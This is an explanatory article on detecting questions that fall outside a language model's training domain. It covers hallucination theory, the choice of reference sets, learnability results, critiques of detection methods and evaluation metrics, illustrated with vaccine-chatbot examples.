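# Detecting Questions Outside a Language Model's Training Domain

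## Language models, training data and the idea of a warning flag

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as a specified reference set of examples, such as a model's training texts. For language models, the aim is to detect when a user's question is unlike the training material and to flag it, through a separate program or in the model's own reply, before anyone relies on the answer. The methods come from statistics and earlier work on classifiers, but language models pose the problem in a new form because they return a well-formed answer to almost anything.

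Suppose a health department runs a chatbot to answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines, and a user asks it whether a worker who repays a signing bonus two years later can recover the income tax already paid on it. Few people ever need the tax rule that applies, and the chatbot's knowledge base of vaccine answers doesn't cover it. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches its knowledge base for the entries most similar to the question and passes them, with the question, to a language model that writes the reply. The search always returns something, perhaps an entry on what a vaccine dose costs. The model then writes a confident paragraph about bonuses and tax years. The paragraph may be right, but a wrong one would look just the same, and either would appear under the health department's name.

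With a flag added, a small program compares the question with the knowledge base, finds it very unlike anything there, and stops the model from answering. The user instead sees a message saying that the service covers only vaccines and that the tax authority can help. The program has established that the knowledge base offers no support for an answer, but not whether the model's answer would have been correct.

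The tax question is invented, but the chatbot has a real counterpart in VIRA, the Vaccine Information Resource Assistant, which Johns Hopkins University and IBM launched in July 2021. Gretz, Toledo and colleagues (2022) released 8,088 of VIRA's conversations with the public in *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*. VIRA matched each message to at most one concern on a predefined list and returned a reply that experts had written in advance, as Weeks, Sangha and colleagues (2023) explain in *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot*. At worst, a tax question would have drawn a short paragraph about vaccines, and the user would have seen the mismatch at once. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) later used VIRA's logs to study a version in which OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the replies.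 That version can produce what they call "fluent but unjustified responses", in which the mismatch is no longer visible to the user.

### Why a model answers everything

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program running the model picks a token, usually one of the more probable, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

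p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, whatever text came before, so there is always a token to pick. The procedure has no separate state for "no answer available". A reply such as "I don't know" is generated like any other string of tokens, and it tends to appear only where training has made it probable.

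Developers first set these probabilities by pretraining, in which they adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of the text in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, and rewards true ones only when they are also plausible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named a closed-end investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

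Their explanation turns on how often things recur in the corpus. Grammar, spelling and politeness recur everywhere, so a model learns them well. A single person's birthday may occur once or never. To make this precise they divide the plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and set up a classification exercise with an equal mix of valid training text and randomly drawn errors. The model itself serves as the classifier: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They then prove that

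error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution. For a birthday missing from the corpus, 364 wrong dates stand against one right one, so |V|/|E| is small. No pattern separates the right date from the others, so the misclassification rate can approach one half, and the bound on the error rate approaches one. In a simplified setting the result becomes a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Country capitals occur over and over, and models seldom miss them.

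A rare tax rule is more like the birthday than the capital, because few pages of the training corpus, if any, state it. The model learns grammar from the whole corpus, so its sentence about the rule will be grammatical whether or not the corpus contains the rule. A fluent reply is therefore no evidence that the corpus covered the subject, though the probabilities behind the reply may still carry some evidence, and one family of detectors uses them. The lower bound on the error rate applies to models straight out of pretraining, with a small δ. Later training can push the error rate below the bound by making the model less calibrated in this sense, for instance by teaching it to abstain.

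In that later training, called fine-tuning, developers continue to adjust the parameters on a much smaller and narrower set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. They then collect people's ratings of the model's answers and train it toward the kind that raters preferred. This reduces invented answers but has not eliminated them. It also gives the model a second body of training data, so a question can be typical of the web corpus but unlike the fine-tuning examples. Which of the two should count as the reference set is one of several disputes over what "outside" means.

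Deployment adds another boundary, because the operator usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and often uses it to specify which subjects the assistant should handle. The chatbot *TBAid*, for example, is a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a system prompt that restricts it to tuberculosis and a keyword filter in front of the model. A system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining about heart disease or income tax, and only the instruction keeps it from using that knowledge in its answers.

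Training data also stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, give this as a reason why even models trained on enormous corpora need OOD detection. VIRA's history shows how quickly a subject can change. Its list of concerns grew from 100 to 181, and questions about the Omicron variant surged in December 2021, five months after launch. A model whose training data ended in summer 2021 would have had no information about Omicron, yet a question about it would have looked like any other vaccine question.

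### What counts as a flag

Shared words are a poor guide to whether two questions are similar. "Can I get the shot while breastfeeding?" and "Is the vaccine safe for nursing mothers?" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no words. Detectors therefore often work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. Training places the embeddings of texts with similar meanings close together. The embedding model that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used for detection assigns 768 numbers to each question. The embeddings of the two breastfeeding questions should be close together, and the embedding of the signing bonus question should be far from both.

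A flag is any signal that a question lies outside the reference set. Lang and colleagues write a common detector design as f(x) = d(g(x)), where g turns the question x into a representation such as an embedding, and d turns the representation into a score that rises with unfamiliarity. Someone chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every question that scores above it.

Much depends on the choice of threshold, as VIRA illustrates. Its score measured confidence in the best match, so a low score was the warning sign, and the system treated a message as unmatched when the score fell below 0.296. Gretz and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which more than 85% of the matches were right on a held-out set of 664 phrasings. On 2,139 further phrasings, 88% of the classifier's matches were right, and it found the right match for 77% of all the phrasings. These figures imply that it offered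 a match for about seven in eight phrasings. The rest were false alarms, because every phrasing expressed a concern on the list. The threshold was also tuned only to limit mix-ups among vaccine questions, using none from outside the list, so the tuning did not show how well it would catch a question about tax.

A flag can also be a statement in the model's reply. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), sorts such statements into five types: a statement that the model cannot assist, a challenge to the question's premise, a presentation of several views without a choice between them, a cautious answer with a disclaimer, and a refusal for lack of knowledge or certainty. Some replies combine a statement that the model cannot answer with a guess at the answer. Researchers have to find these statements in free text, either by matching key phrases or by having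 a person or another model read the replies.

A warning written in the model's answer needs no extra machinery, but the model produces it by the same next-token process as everything else it writes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates and no warning that it didn't know.

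### What a system can do with a flag

The simplest response is to abstain, but the user then misses an answer that might have been good. A system can also redirect the user to a better source or a better question. When VIRA's classifier was unsure, the system showed a menu of the three most likely concerns, along with options for "none of these" and for a message that expressed no concern. *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* describes MedEduChat, a chatbot that declined questions outside its scope, such as "What is my survival rate?", and referred patients to their own clinicians. If reliable information existed on such a question, it provided links to medical sources.

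Redirection can go wrong too. When a user asked *TBAid* for the symptoms of a heart attack, it replied that its "expertise is strictly limited to Tuberculosis" and told the user to consult a healthcare provider immediately. It then listed the symptoms of tuberculosis, including chest pain, and that list is dangerous for someone with chest pain to read.

The remaining option is to answer with a warning. The user still gets the useful answers but has to check them, which suits a tax question better than a question about a drug dose. Wen and colleagues count a cautious answer with a disclaimer as abstention, so their definition will produce a higher count than one that includes only replies with no definite answer.

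Detecting out-of-domain questions does not replace a filter for harmful requests. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues separate whether the knowledge base can support an answer from whether policy allows one. A knowledge base on substance use may fully cover a question that the operator does not want answered, while the signing-bonus question is harmless but has no support.

### From outliers to free text

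Statisticians set thresholds for unusual observations long before language models existed. In 1852 Benjamin Peirce proposed a criterion for rejecting doubtful measurements. John Tukey's later rule flags any value outside the range from Q₁ − k(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data and k is a constant, often 1.5. An outlier is a value that differs markedly from the rest, but it may well come from the same source, so such thresholds can produce false alarms. In normally distributed data, about one observation in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance alone.

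Novelty detection compares each new item with stored examples of normal ones, whereas earlier methods looked for odd members of a finished sample. This mattered in Cold War radar, where an unusual reflection could mean a new type of aircraft.

Work on image and text classifiers defined the problem more precisely. A classifier has a fixed list of K classes, and its designers usually assume that every input belongs to one of them, which is called the closed-world assumption. Lang and colleagues define OOD detection by dropping that assumption and allowing test inputs to fall into an extra class, K + 1, for everything outside the training labels. A standard classifier has no such class and divides a total probability of one among its K classes whatever the input. If its only classes are cat breeds, it will still rank one breed highest for a picture of a dog. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel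 used that highest probability as the score, because it should be lower for inputs that fit no class. VIRA's confidence threshold is a similar method, with K equal to 181.

A model that writes free text has no such list. Its possible outputs are strings of tokens, so there is no class K + 1 for the tax question to fall into. Definitions have been slow to reflect this. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) sets out to redefine the task for large models, but its definition of OOD detection still starts from a set of known classes. Lang and colleagues describe an early method for generated text, used in summarisation and translation, that measures how far an input or output lies from a set of background examples. That set replaces the class list as the reference, and someone has to choose it.

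Without a class list, an out-of-domain question is also no longer certain to get a wrong answer. VIRA would get any question outside its list wrong, since none of its prepared replies could fit. GPT-4o might answer the same question about the signing bonus correctly from something in its pretraining data, and it might also get a routine vaccine question wrong.

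## What it means for a question to lie outside the training domain

Whether the signing-bonus question is outside the training domain depends on the data it is compared with. It would be out of place in a vaccine knowledge base and routine on a tax forum, and it may appear somewhere in a web corpus. Much research doesn't specify the comparison. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of out-of-distribution (OOD) and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only in limited cases.

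In the usual formal definition, which Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) adopt in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, the reference set is a sample from one distribution, D_in. Once deployed, the system meets questions from a mixture:

D_α = (1 − α) D_in + α D_out

Here D_out is some other distribution, and α is the share of questions that come from it. A question is OOD if it came from D_out. Because the label depends on the question's source, the same sentence can be OOD in one case but not in another. For example, "Do I have to pay for it?" could come from someone who wants a vaccine or from someone who has repaid a bonus.

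An outlier, by contrast, is improbable under D_in. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give an example of data that come from a different distribution but are not outliers. The inside data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outside data follow one with the same mean and a tiny standard deviation ε. Nearly all the outside values fall close to 0, where the inside density is highest, so their average log-density under the inside distribution is higher than that of the inside data, by (1 − ε²)/2. The same can happen with text. If a script sends a chatbot "Is the vaccine safe?" a thousand times, the questions come from a different source than the public's, but each one looks typical.

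### Five reference sets

A deployed chatbot has at least five candidate reference sets, each with its own test. A question is outside the pretraining corpus if the corpus contains little or no text relevant to it. It is outside the fine-tuning data if it differs markedly from the example questions in subject or form. It falls after the knowledge cutoff if the right answer depends on something that happened later. It is outside a fixed knowledge base if no entry can support an answer, and outside the declared scope if the operator did not name its subject. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) treats that last case as OOD detection too, with the in-scope requests as the reference distribution.

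Suppose a model has a knowledge cutoff of June 2021, and its developers fine-tuned it on formally worded questions about general medical facts. A health department gives it a knowledge base on COVID-19 vaccines, which staff keep up to date, and a system prompt that restricts it to that subject. In January 2022 users ask it six questions.

| Question | Pretraining corpus | Fine-tuning data | Period before the cutoff | Knowledge base | Declared scope |
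|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many doses do I need? | inside | inside | outside | inside | inside |
| Does a booster protect against Omicron? | outside | inside | outside | inside | inside |
| Can I recover the tax on a signing bonus I repaid? | uncertain | outside | inside | outside | outside |
| What are the symptoms of a heart attack? | inside | inside | inside | outside | outside |
| Which vaccine did my clinic give me in March 2021? | outside | outside | inside | outside | inside |
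| does the jab mess w ur milk if ur breastfeeding | inside | outside | inside | inside | inside |

No two rows of the table match. The corpus contains many answers to the question about doses, but they predate the general advice on boosters, so the model would fluently repeat old guidance unless the knowledge base corrected it. The clinic question concerns an event that happened before the cutoff but never appeared on the web. The model could probably describe a heart attack well, so that question is outside only because of the operator's choices.

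Which column to use depends on the purpose of the flag. An operator worried about errors from the model's memory needs the corpus and the cutoff, while one who wants every answer to rest on an approved text needs the knowledge base.

A detector can score worse than guessing if its reference set contains items that the test counts as outside the training domain. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that a random outside item gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random inside one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents. The test treated memos as the outside class, but both the model's training data and the detector's reference set contained memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from training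 and refitted everything, the same detector reached 0.911.

### Questions that resemble outside questions

Several other kinds of question also need something other than a plain answer. With the vaccine knowledge base as the reference set, "Is it safe to take them together?" is ambiguous. Only the user knows which medicines are meant, so the remedy is to ask. "Why does the vaccine contain a microchip?" has a false premise, but a good knowledge base will have an entry that corrects it, so the question is inside the domain. A request to schedule three doses around a course of chemotherapy is difficult, even if the entries contain every fact required.

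Some questions, such as "Will the next variant be milder?", are unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, and usage varies on whether they count as outside the training domain. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, count unanswerable questions as a form of out-of-distribution input for a question-answering system. If the domain is a fixed knowledge base, the question about variants is outside it unless some entry explains why nobody can predict them.

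The hardest case to classify is a question on a familiar subject whose answer the model has not learned. For example, DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday wrong three times. Biographical questions are among the most ordinary a model receives, so a detector that compares a question's subject with those in the training data would not flag this one.

Harmful questions can be inside or outside the training domain, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues treat support and permission as separate axes. Each cell below gives the response they recommend for one combination, with an invented example for the vaccine chatbot.

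| | Policy permits an answer | Policy forbids an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base supports an answer | Answer from the knowledge base: "Is the vaccine safe for nursing mothers?" | Refuse: "Which side effects should I fake to get an exemption?" |
| Knowledge base does not support an answer | Abstain or redirect: the signing-bonus question | Abstain, and optionally flag: "How do I forge a vaccination card?" |

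Real hostile messages show why two axes are needed. Users of the forum 4chan once attacked VIRA with malicious queries, some of which were answerable from the COVID-19 knowledge base. The researchers therefore labelled 201 of these queries by hand, considering only whether they were answerable. In their tests across subject domains, they used a simpler rule and counted queries from other domains as outside. That rule can give a different label from the definition, since a query from another domain may still have an answer in the knowledge base.

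### Near and far, subject and style

Outside questions also vary in their distance from the training domain. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines near OOD samples as those close to the training set and easy to confuse with inside samples, and far OOD samples as those well beyond its boundary. For the vaccine chatbot, "Does the flu vaccine cause a fever?" is near, while the question about the signing bonus is far. The near question is more dangerous for a retrieval system because the search will return an entry about fever after a COVID-19 vaccine, making the answer look well supported.

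This distance depends on how the text is represented, so a question can be near the training data in one embedding and far from it in another. Researchers usually avoid this problem by using datasets to define the near and far cases. For the far case, Shaheen and Mendelson used newsgroup posts as the reference set and took the outside texts from other collections, such as film reviews. For the near case, they split a single dataset by topic, so that inside and outside texts shared a style. The near and far cases lie on a scale with no natural cut-off, which is why *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* has the subtitle *A Sorites Paradox*, after the puzzle about how many grains make a heap.

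A text can move away from the reference set in its subject or in its style. Arora and colleagues make this precise for classifiers. They split the representation of a text x into two parts,

φ(x) = [φ_s(x); φ_b(x)]

where the semantic features φ_s vary with the correct label and the background features φ_b do not. A semantic shift changes the first part, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the second, as when a classifier of film reviews meets book reviews. "Movie" becomes "book", but "beautifully" still signals praise.

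That example shows that background can include subject as well as style. Films and books are different subjects, but they count as background here only because the task is to judge whether a review is favourable. For a chatbot, the nearest thing to a label is the right answer, so a change of subject is usually a semantic shift and a change of wording is usually a background shift. The slang question about breastfeeding is a background shift because it has the same right answer as the formal version.

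A background shift can barely change a model's accuracy or sharply reduce it. A classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on short film reviews was right on 93.8% of such reviews and 94.4% of Yelp business reviews. But a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy on sentence pairs from a different collection.

Detectors also differ in which kinds of outside text they catch best. On the Yelp reviews, a detector based on the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.575, while one based on the probability a language model assigned to the text reached 0.987. On news stories from unseen categories, the confidence detector did better, with an AUROC of 0.789 against 0.602. The language-model detector is more sensitive to style, so a system that uses it may reject questions written in slang even when its knowledge base contains the answer.

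### Does a web-trained model have an outside?

Shaheen and Mendelson write that training on web-scale corpora has made the boundary between inside and outside "blurry". One can push the thought further and argue that it has abolished the boundary:

1. Developers pretrain models on a very large and varied share of the text on the web.
2. People mostly ask about things that other people have written about there.
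3. The corpus therefore contains text similar to almost any question.
4. A question is inside the training domain if the corpus contains text similar to it.
5. So almost no question is outside.

This argument has considerable merit. Anything that isn't a cat is clearly outside the domain of a cat-breed classifier, but nobody can name a school subject that is clearly outside GPT-4o's corpus. However, the argument concerns only one of the five reference sets. Even if it were sound, the signing-bonus question would still be outside the vaccine knowledge base and the operator's scope.

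Rare facts are a reason not to infer that a question is inside the training domain just because the corpus contains similar text. A corpus can contain many texts on a subject and still lack the one fact needed to answer a question, as with the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues analysed. We could still count birthday questions as inside the domain and say that only the answers are missing, but this makes the classification much less useful, because being inside the domain then gives no reason to expect a good answer.

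New events undermine the claim that the corpus contains something similar to almost any question, because the corpus stops at the cutoff and people ask about later news. (Tests built from post-cutoff questions belong with the work on training models to admit ignorance.) For a model trained before Omicron appeared, a question about it also resembles thousands of older questions about variants, so a similarity measure would again wrongly place it inside the training domain. Questions about private data challenge the claim's premise about what people ask. Employees ask about their firm's leave policy and patients ask about their own records, and a larger web corpus would not help with either.

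It is harder to judge whether a question lies outside the training domain when it combines familiar parts in a new way. Ten thousand topics, taken four at a time, give more than 400 trillion combinations, so no corpus can include a text on each. But a model can still be right about combinations it has never seen. For example, a model that has learned to carry digits will correctly add two random twenty-digit numbers, even though they have almost certainly never appeared together in a sum. This question is outside the training domain if similarity is measured between whole texts, but inside it if similarity is measured between their parts. The definition of similarity does not specify which to compare, so the argument is more vague than wrong.

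Finally, many developers do not disclose their corpora, so nobody else can check whether the corpus contains something similar to a given question. A researcher who calls a test question "outside" for such a model is therefore guessing. Balachandran could trace the misplaced memos because the training set was open to inspection, and could confirm the diagnosis by deleting them and retraining. People without access to a model's training set can do neither. In practice, this favours reference sets that people can inspect, such as a knowledge base, a written scope or a published cutoff date.

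### When detection is learnable

Even with an agreed reference set, a detector is normally trained only on examples from inside it. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when those examples can be enough, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the results. Roughly, detection is learnable for a family of pairs of inside and outside distributions if a single procedure, given enough inside examples, performs arbitrarily close to the best available rule for every pair in the family.

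The first obstacle is overlap. The error of a rule h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is its error on inside questions and R_out its error on outside ones. A rule that passes everything has R_in = 0, and a rule that flags everything has R_out = 0. If some questions can come from either source, like "Do I have to pay for it?", no single rule achieves both. The best trade-off depends on α and on D_out, and the learner has seen neither. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is therefore not learnable over the family of all possible pairs, for any set of rules that offers a real choice.

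Fang and colleagues show that, for many standard sets of rules, detection can be impossible even if the two sources never produce the same question. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a stronger result. Without any restriction on the rules, and with no fixed limit on the number of examples, detection can remain impossible, because any finite sample fits infinitely many inside-outside pairs. For example, a thousand questions about COVID-19 vaccines are consistent with a domain of COVID-19 vaccines, of vaccines generally, or of public health, so we cannot tell from the sample whether a flu question is outside. Someone has to specify the domain's limits by declaring a scope.

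Far OOD is more tractable. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that every possible outside point lies more than a distance τ from every possible inside point. Their procedure accepts a point only if no outside source consistent with the sample could have produced it. Given the assumed gap, this means accepting every point within τ of a known example and flagging the rest. The procedure never accepts an outside point, and false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the inside region. If that region has a bounded size, one can also state in advance how many examples are enough.

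These theorems rule out a detector that works for every reference set and every outside source, and Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms. Because the theorems concern worst cases, they do not predict how well a given detector will do on real questions.

### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common methods are flawed in principle. Detectors built on a trained classifier measure either how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples or how uncertain the classifier is about which label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, which is what a detector is meant to determine.

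A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate new kinds of input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and a distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Even with features from the largest model in the study, which was trained on internet-scale data, a separate classifier trained on labelled in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) examples still had more than 5% error on a hard near-OOD set.

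A model's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input lies inside its training domain, because an inside input can be truly ambiguous and an outside one can fit a label well. Li and colleagues used a BART text model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and set a confidence threshold that 95% of inside examples passed. More than 95% of the examples from one outside dataset, SNLI, also passed, as did more than 92% from another, QNLI. The confidence on SNLI was mostly justified, because SNLI has the same task and labels, and a similar model tested by Arora and colleagues lost only about four points of accuracy there. The confidence on QNLI is much harder to justify, because QNLI pairs questions with sentences and the original labels don't apply.

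Modelling the inside data directly, as a language model does with text, doesn't remove the difficulty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is outside rises with p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of the inside data supplies only p(x). Li and colleagues illustrate this with inside data centred on 0 and outside data centred on 2. The best model of the inside data is centred on 0 and gives −2 and 2 the same density, so its scores don't distinguish them. A model centred far to the left fits the inside data badly but detects outside data better, because its density falls steadily from left to right and larger values therefore score as more unusual.

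Zhang and Wischik had made a similar diagnosis three years earlier but were more hopeful. If "outside" means "from another distribution", a detector should compare two distributions, and the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x) gives the fewest misses for any fixed rate of false alarms, by a classical result in statistics. But someone must supply a stand-in for p_out, and Li and colleagues doubt that this is realistic where each outside input is different. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as its inside classes and an extra class of cups and skyscrapers for everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as outside, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Zhang and Wischik leave open how well a stand-in generalises. A chatbot operator can find one more easily than the designer of a self-driving car, since logs and public forums contain plenty of off-topic questions,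 though questions just outside the chatbot's domain will be scarcer.

Balachandran responds to Li and colleagues and calls the two findings complementary. The misplaced memos were a mistake in building the test, and removing them fixed the worst of the failure. But across 19 correctly built tests, a classifier trained on labelled outside examples reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. This supports the critique, at least for the image and text classifiers tested.

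*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2022) proposes another approach, "out-of-model-scope" detection, which judges a monitor by how well it catches the model's wrong predictions, regardless of where the inputs came from.

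## When a flag counts as correct

A flag is correct under the domain standard if the question came from outside the reference set, and under the answer standard if the model would have answered the question wrongly. Most research on OOD detection uses the domain standard, while the "out-of-model-scope" proposal of Guérin and colleagues uses the answer standard. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat the two as separate tasks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*. OOD detection means finding inputs unlike the training data, and misclassification detection means finding wrong predictions on inputs that resemble it.

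Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions, and someone checks where each one came from and whether the model's answer would have been right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Outside | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A detector that flags exactly the 25 outside questions is perfect by the domain standard, but only 15 of its 25 flags (60%) are correct by the answer standard, and it catches only 15 of the 30 wrong answers (50%). If the chatbot abstains on all 25, users lose 10 right answers. A detector that flags exactly the 30 wrong answers is perfect by the answer standard, but half of its flags fall on inside questions, and it misses 10 of the 25 outside ones. No detector can be perfect by both standards unless the model gets every inside question right and every outside question wrong.

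The health department needs the domain standard for its vaccine chatbot because it does not want to publish tax advice, even if the advice is correct. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about the same signing bonus needs the answer standard.

The standards also differ in how researchers obtain the labels. A domain label stays the same whichever model answers, but an answer label applies to one model and may change with the next release. To get answer labels, researchers must see the answer that a flag would have suppressed. They can switch off a separate detector, but if the flag is the model's own "I don't know", they have to ask again and tell the model to guess.

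Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested how well the same detectors identified texts from outside the training domain and how well they predicted the quality of the model's summaries. They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles, then gave it other publishers' articles, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. One detector was a classifier trained to distinguish the embeddings of BBC summaries from those of general web page summaries. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 on every outside collection, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of the summaries (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, averaged over its tokens, was a far worse domain detector, with an AUROC of 0.42 on articles from CNN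 and the Daily Mail. It still predicted the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.30.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors are imperfect by either standard. Suppose one flags 30 of the 100 questions, and 20 of those flagged are outside the domain and 10 are inside. By the domain standard, the 20 are true positives and the 10 are false positives. The 5 outside questions it did not flag are false negatives, and the 65 inside questions it did not flag are true negatives. The common measures combine these four counts.

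| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 20 / (20 + 10) = 67% |
| Recall, or detection rate | Share of outside questions flagged | 20 / (20 + 5) = 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73 |
| False-positive rate | Share of inside questions flagged | 10 / (10 + 65) = 13% |

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the lower of the two. If 25 of 100 questions are outside the training domain, a detector that flags all 100 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. This detector is useless, but the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 62.5%, compared with an F1 of 40%.

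All four measures depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not, because it compares scores in pairs. Suppose three outside questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four inside questions score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each outside question with each inside question gives 12 pairs. The outside question has the higher score in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A tie would count as half.

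The false-positive rate at 95% detection is measured at a fixed recall instead. Suppose a test has 20 outside questions and 200 inside ones. The researcher lowers the threshold until the detector flags 19 of the 20 outside questions, then counts the inside questions it also flags. If it flags 30, the rate is 30/200, or 15%. Some papers reverse the roles. They set the threshold so that 95% of inside questions pass, as Li and colleagues did with their text model, and report how many outside questions also pass.

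A detector can have a high AUROC and still produce many false positives when it has to catch 95% of outside questions. If 90% of the outside questions score above every inside question and the other 10% score below every inside question, the AUROC is 0.90. But to catch 95% of the outside questions, the threshold has to fall below all the inside scores, so the false-positive rate is 100%. A small group of outside questions that look completely ordinary lowers AUROC only slightly, though an operator may care about those questions most.

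Each measure also has a version under the answer standard, where the detector should flag questions the model answers wrongly instead of outside questions. Papers often use the same name for both versions, but their values can differ. If the detector that flags exactly the 25 outside questions gives those questions a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, its AUROC is 1.0 for separating outside questions from inside ones, but 0.68 for separating wrong answers from right ones.

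Some measures mix the standards. In the survey by Wen and colleagues, human labels mark the questions on which a model should abstain. Abstention precision counts an abstention on any other question as a mistake, even if the model would have answered wrongly. But the denominator of abstention recall includes wrong answers to those other questions, as though the model should have abstained on them too. If the labels mark the 25 outside questions, the same detector has an abstention recall of 25 / (25 + 15), or 62.5%, compared with 100% by the domain standard and 50% by the answer standard. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states what it counted.

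### When outside questions are rare

In the invented example, a quarter of the questions are outside. A deployed chatbot may receive far fewer, and this changes the precision even if the detector stays the same. Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions are outside, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest:

- correct flags: 0.95 × 200 = 190
- false alarms: 0.05 × 9,800 = 490
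- precision: 190 / (190 + 490) = 28%

Nearly three in four of the 680 flags are therefore false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of inside and outside questions, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Its AUROC, recall and false-positive rate would not change, because they don't depend on the proportion of outside questions. To reach even 50% precision on the 10,000 questions, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to below 2%.

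The detector does even worse under the answer standard. Suppose the model gets 80% of inside questions and 40% of outside ones right, as in the example of 100 questions, and the detector's mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is right. The 680 flags then block 212 wrong answers and 468 right ones. The model would make 2,080 errors, so the detector catches about a tenth of them. Almost all the errors are on inside questions because there are so many more of these.

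Whether 28% precision is acceptable depends on what the chatbot does after a flag. If it only shows a menu of likely topics, as VIRA does, a user whose question was wrongly flagged has to make one click. If it refuses to answer, 490 people with ordinary vaccine questions get no answer.

### Coverage, error rate and quality

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. In the example of 100 questions, a model that answers everything has a coverage of 100% and an error rate of 30%. If it abstains on the 25 outside questions, its coverage drops to 75% and its error rate among the questions it answers to 15/75, or 20%. Random abstention would leave the expected error rate at 30%. A detector that flagged all 30 wrong answers and no others would reduce the error rate to zero at 70% coverage.

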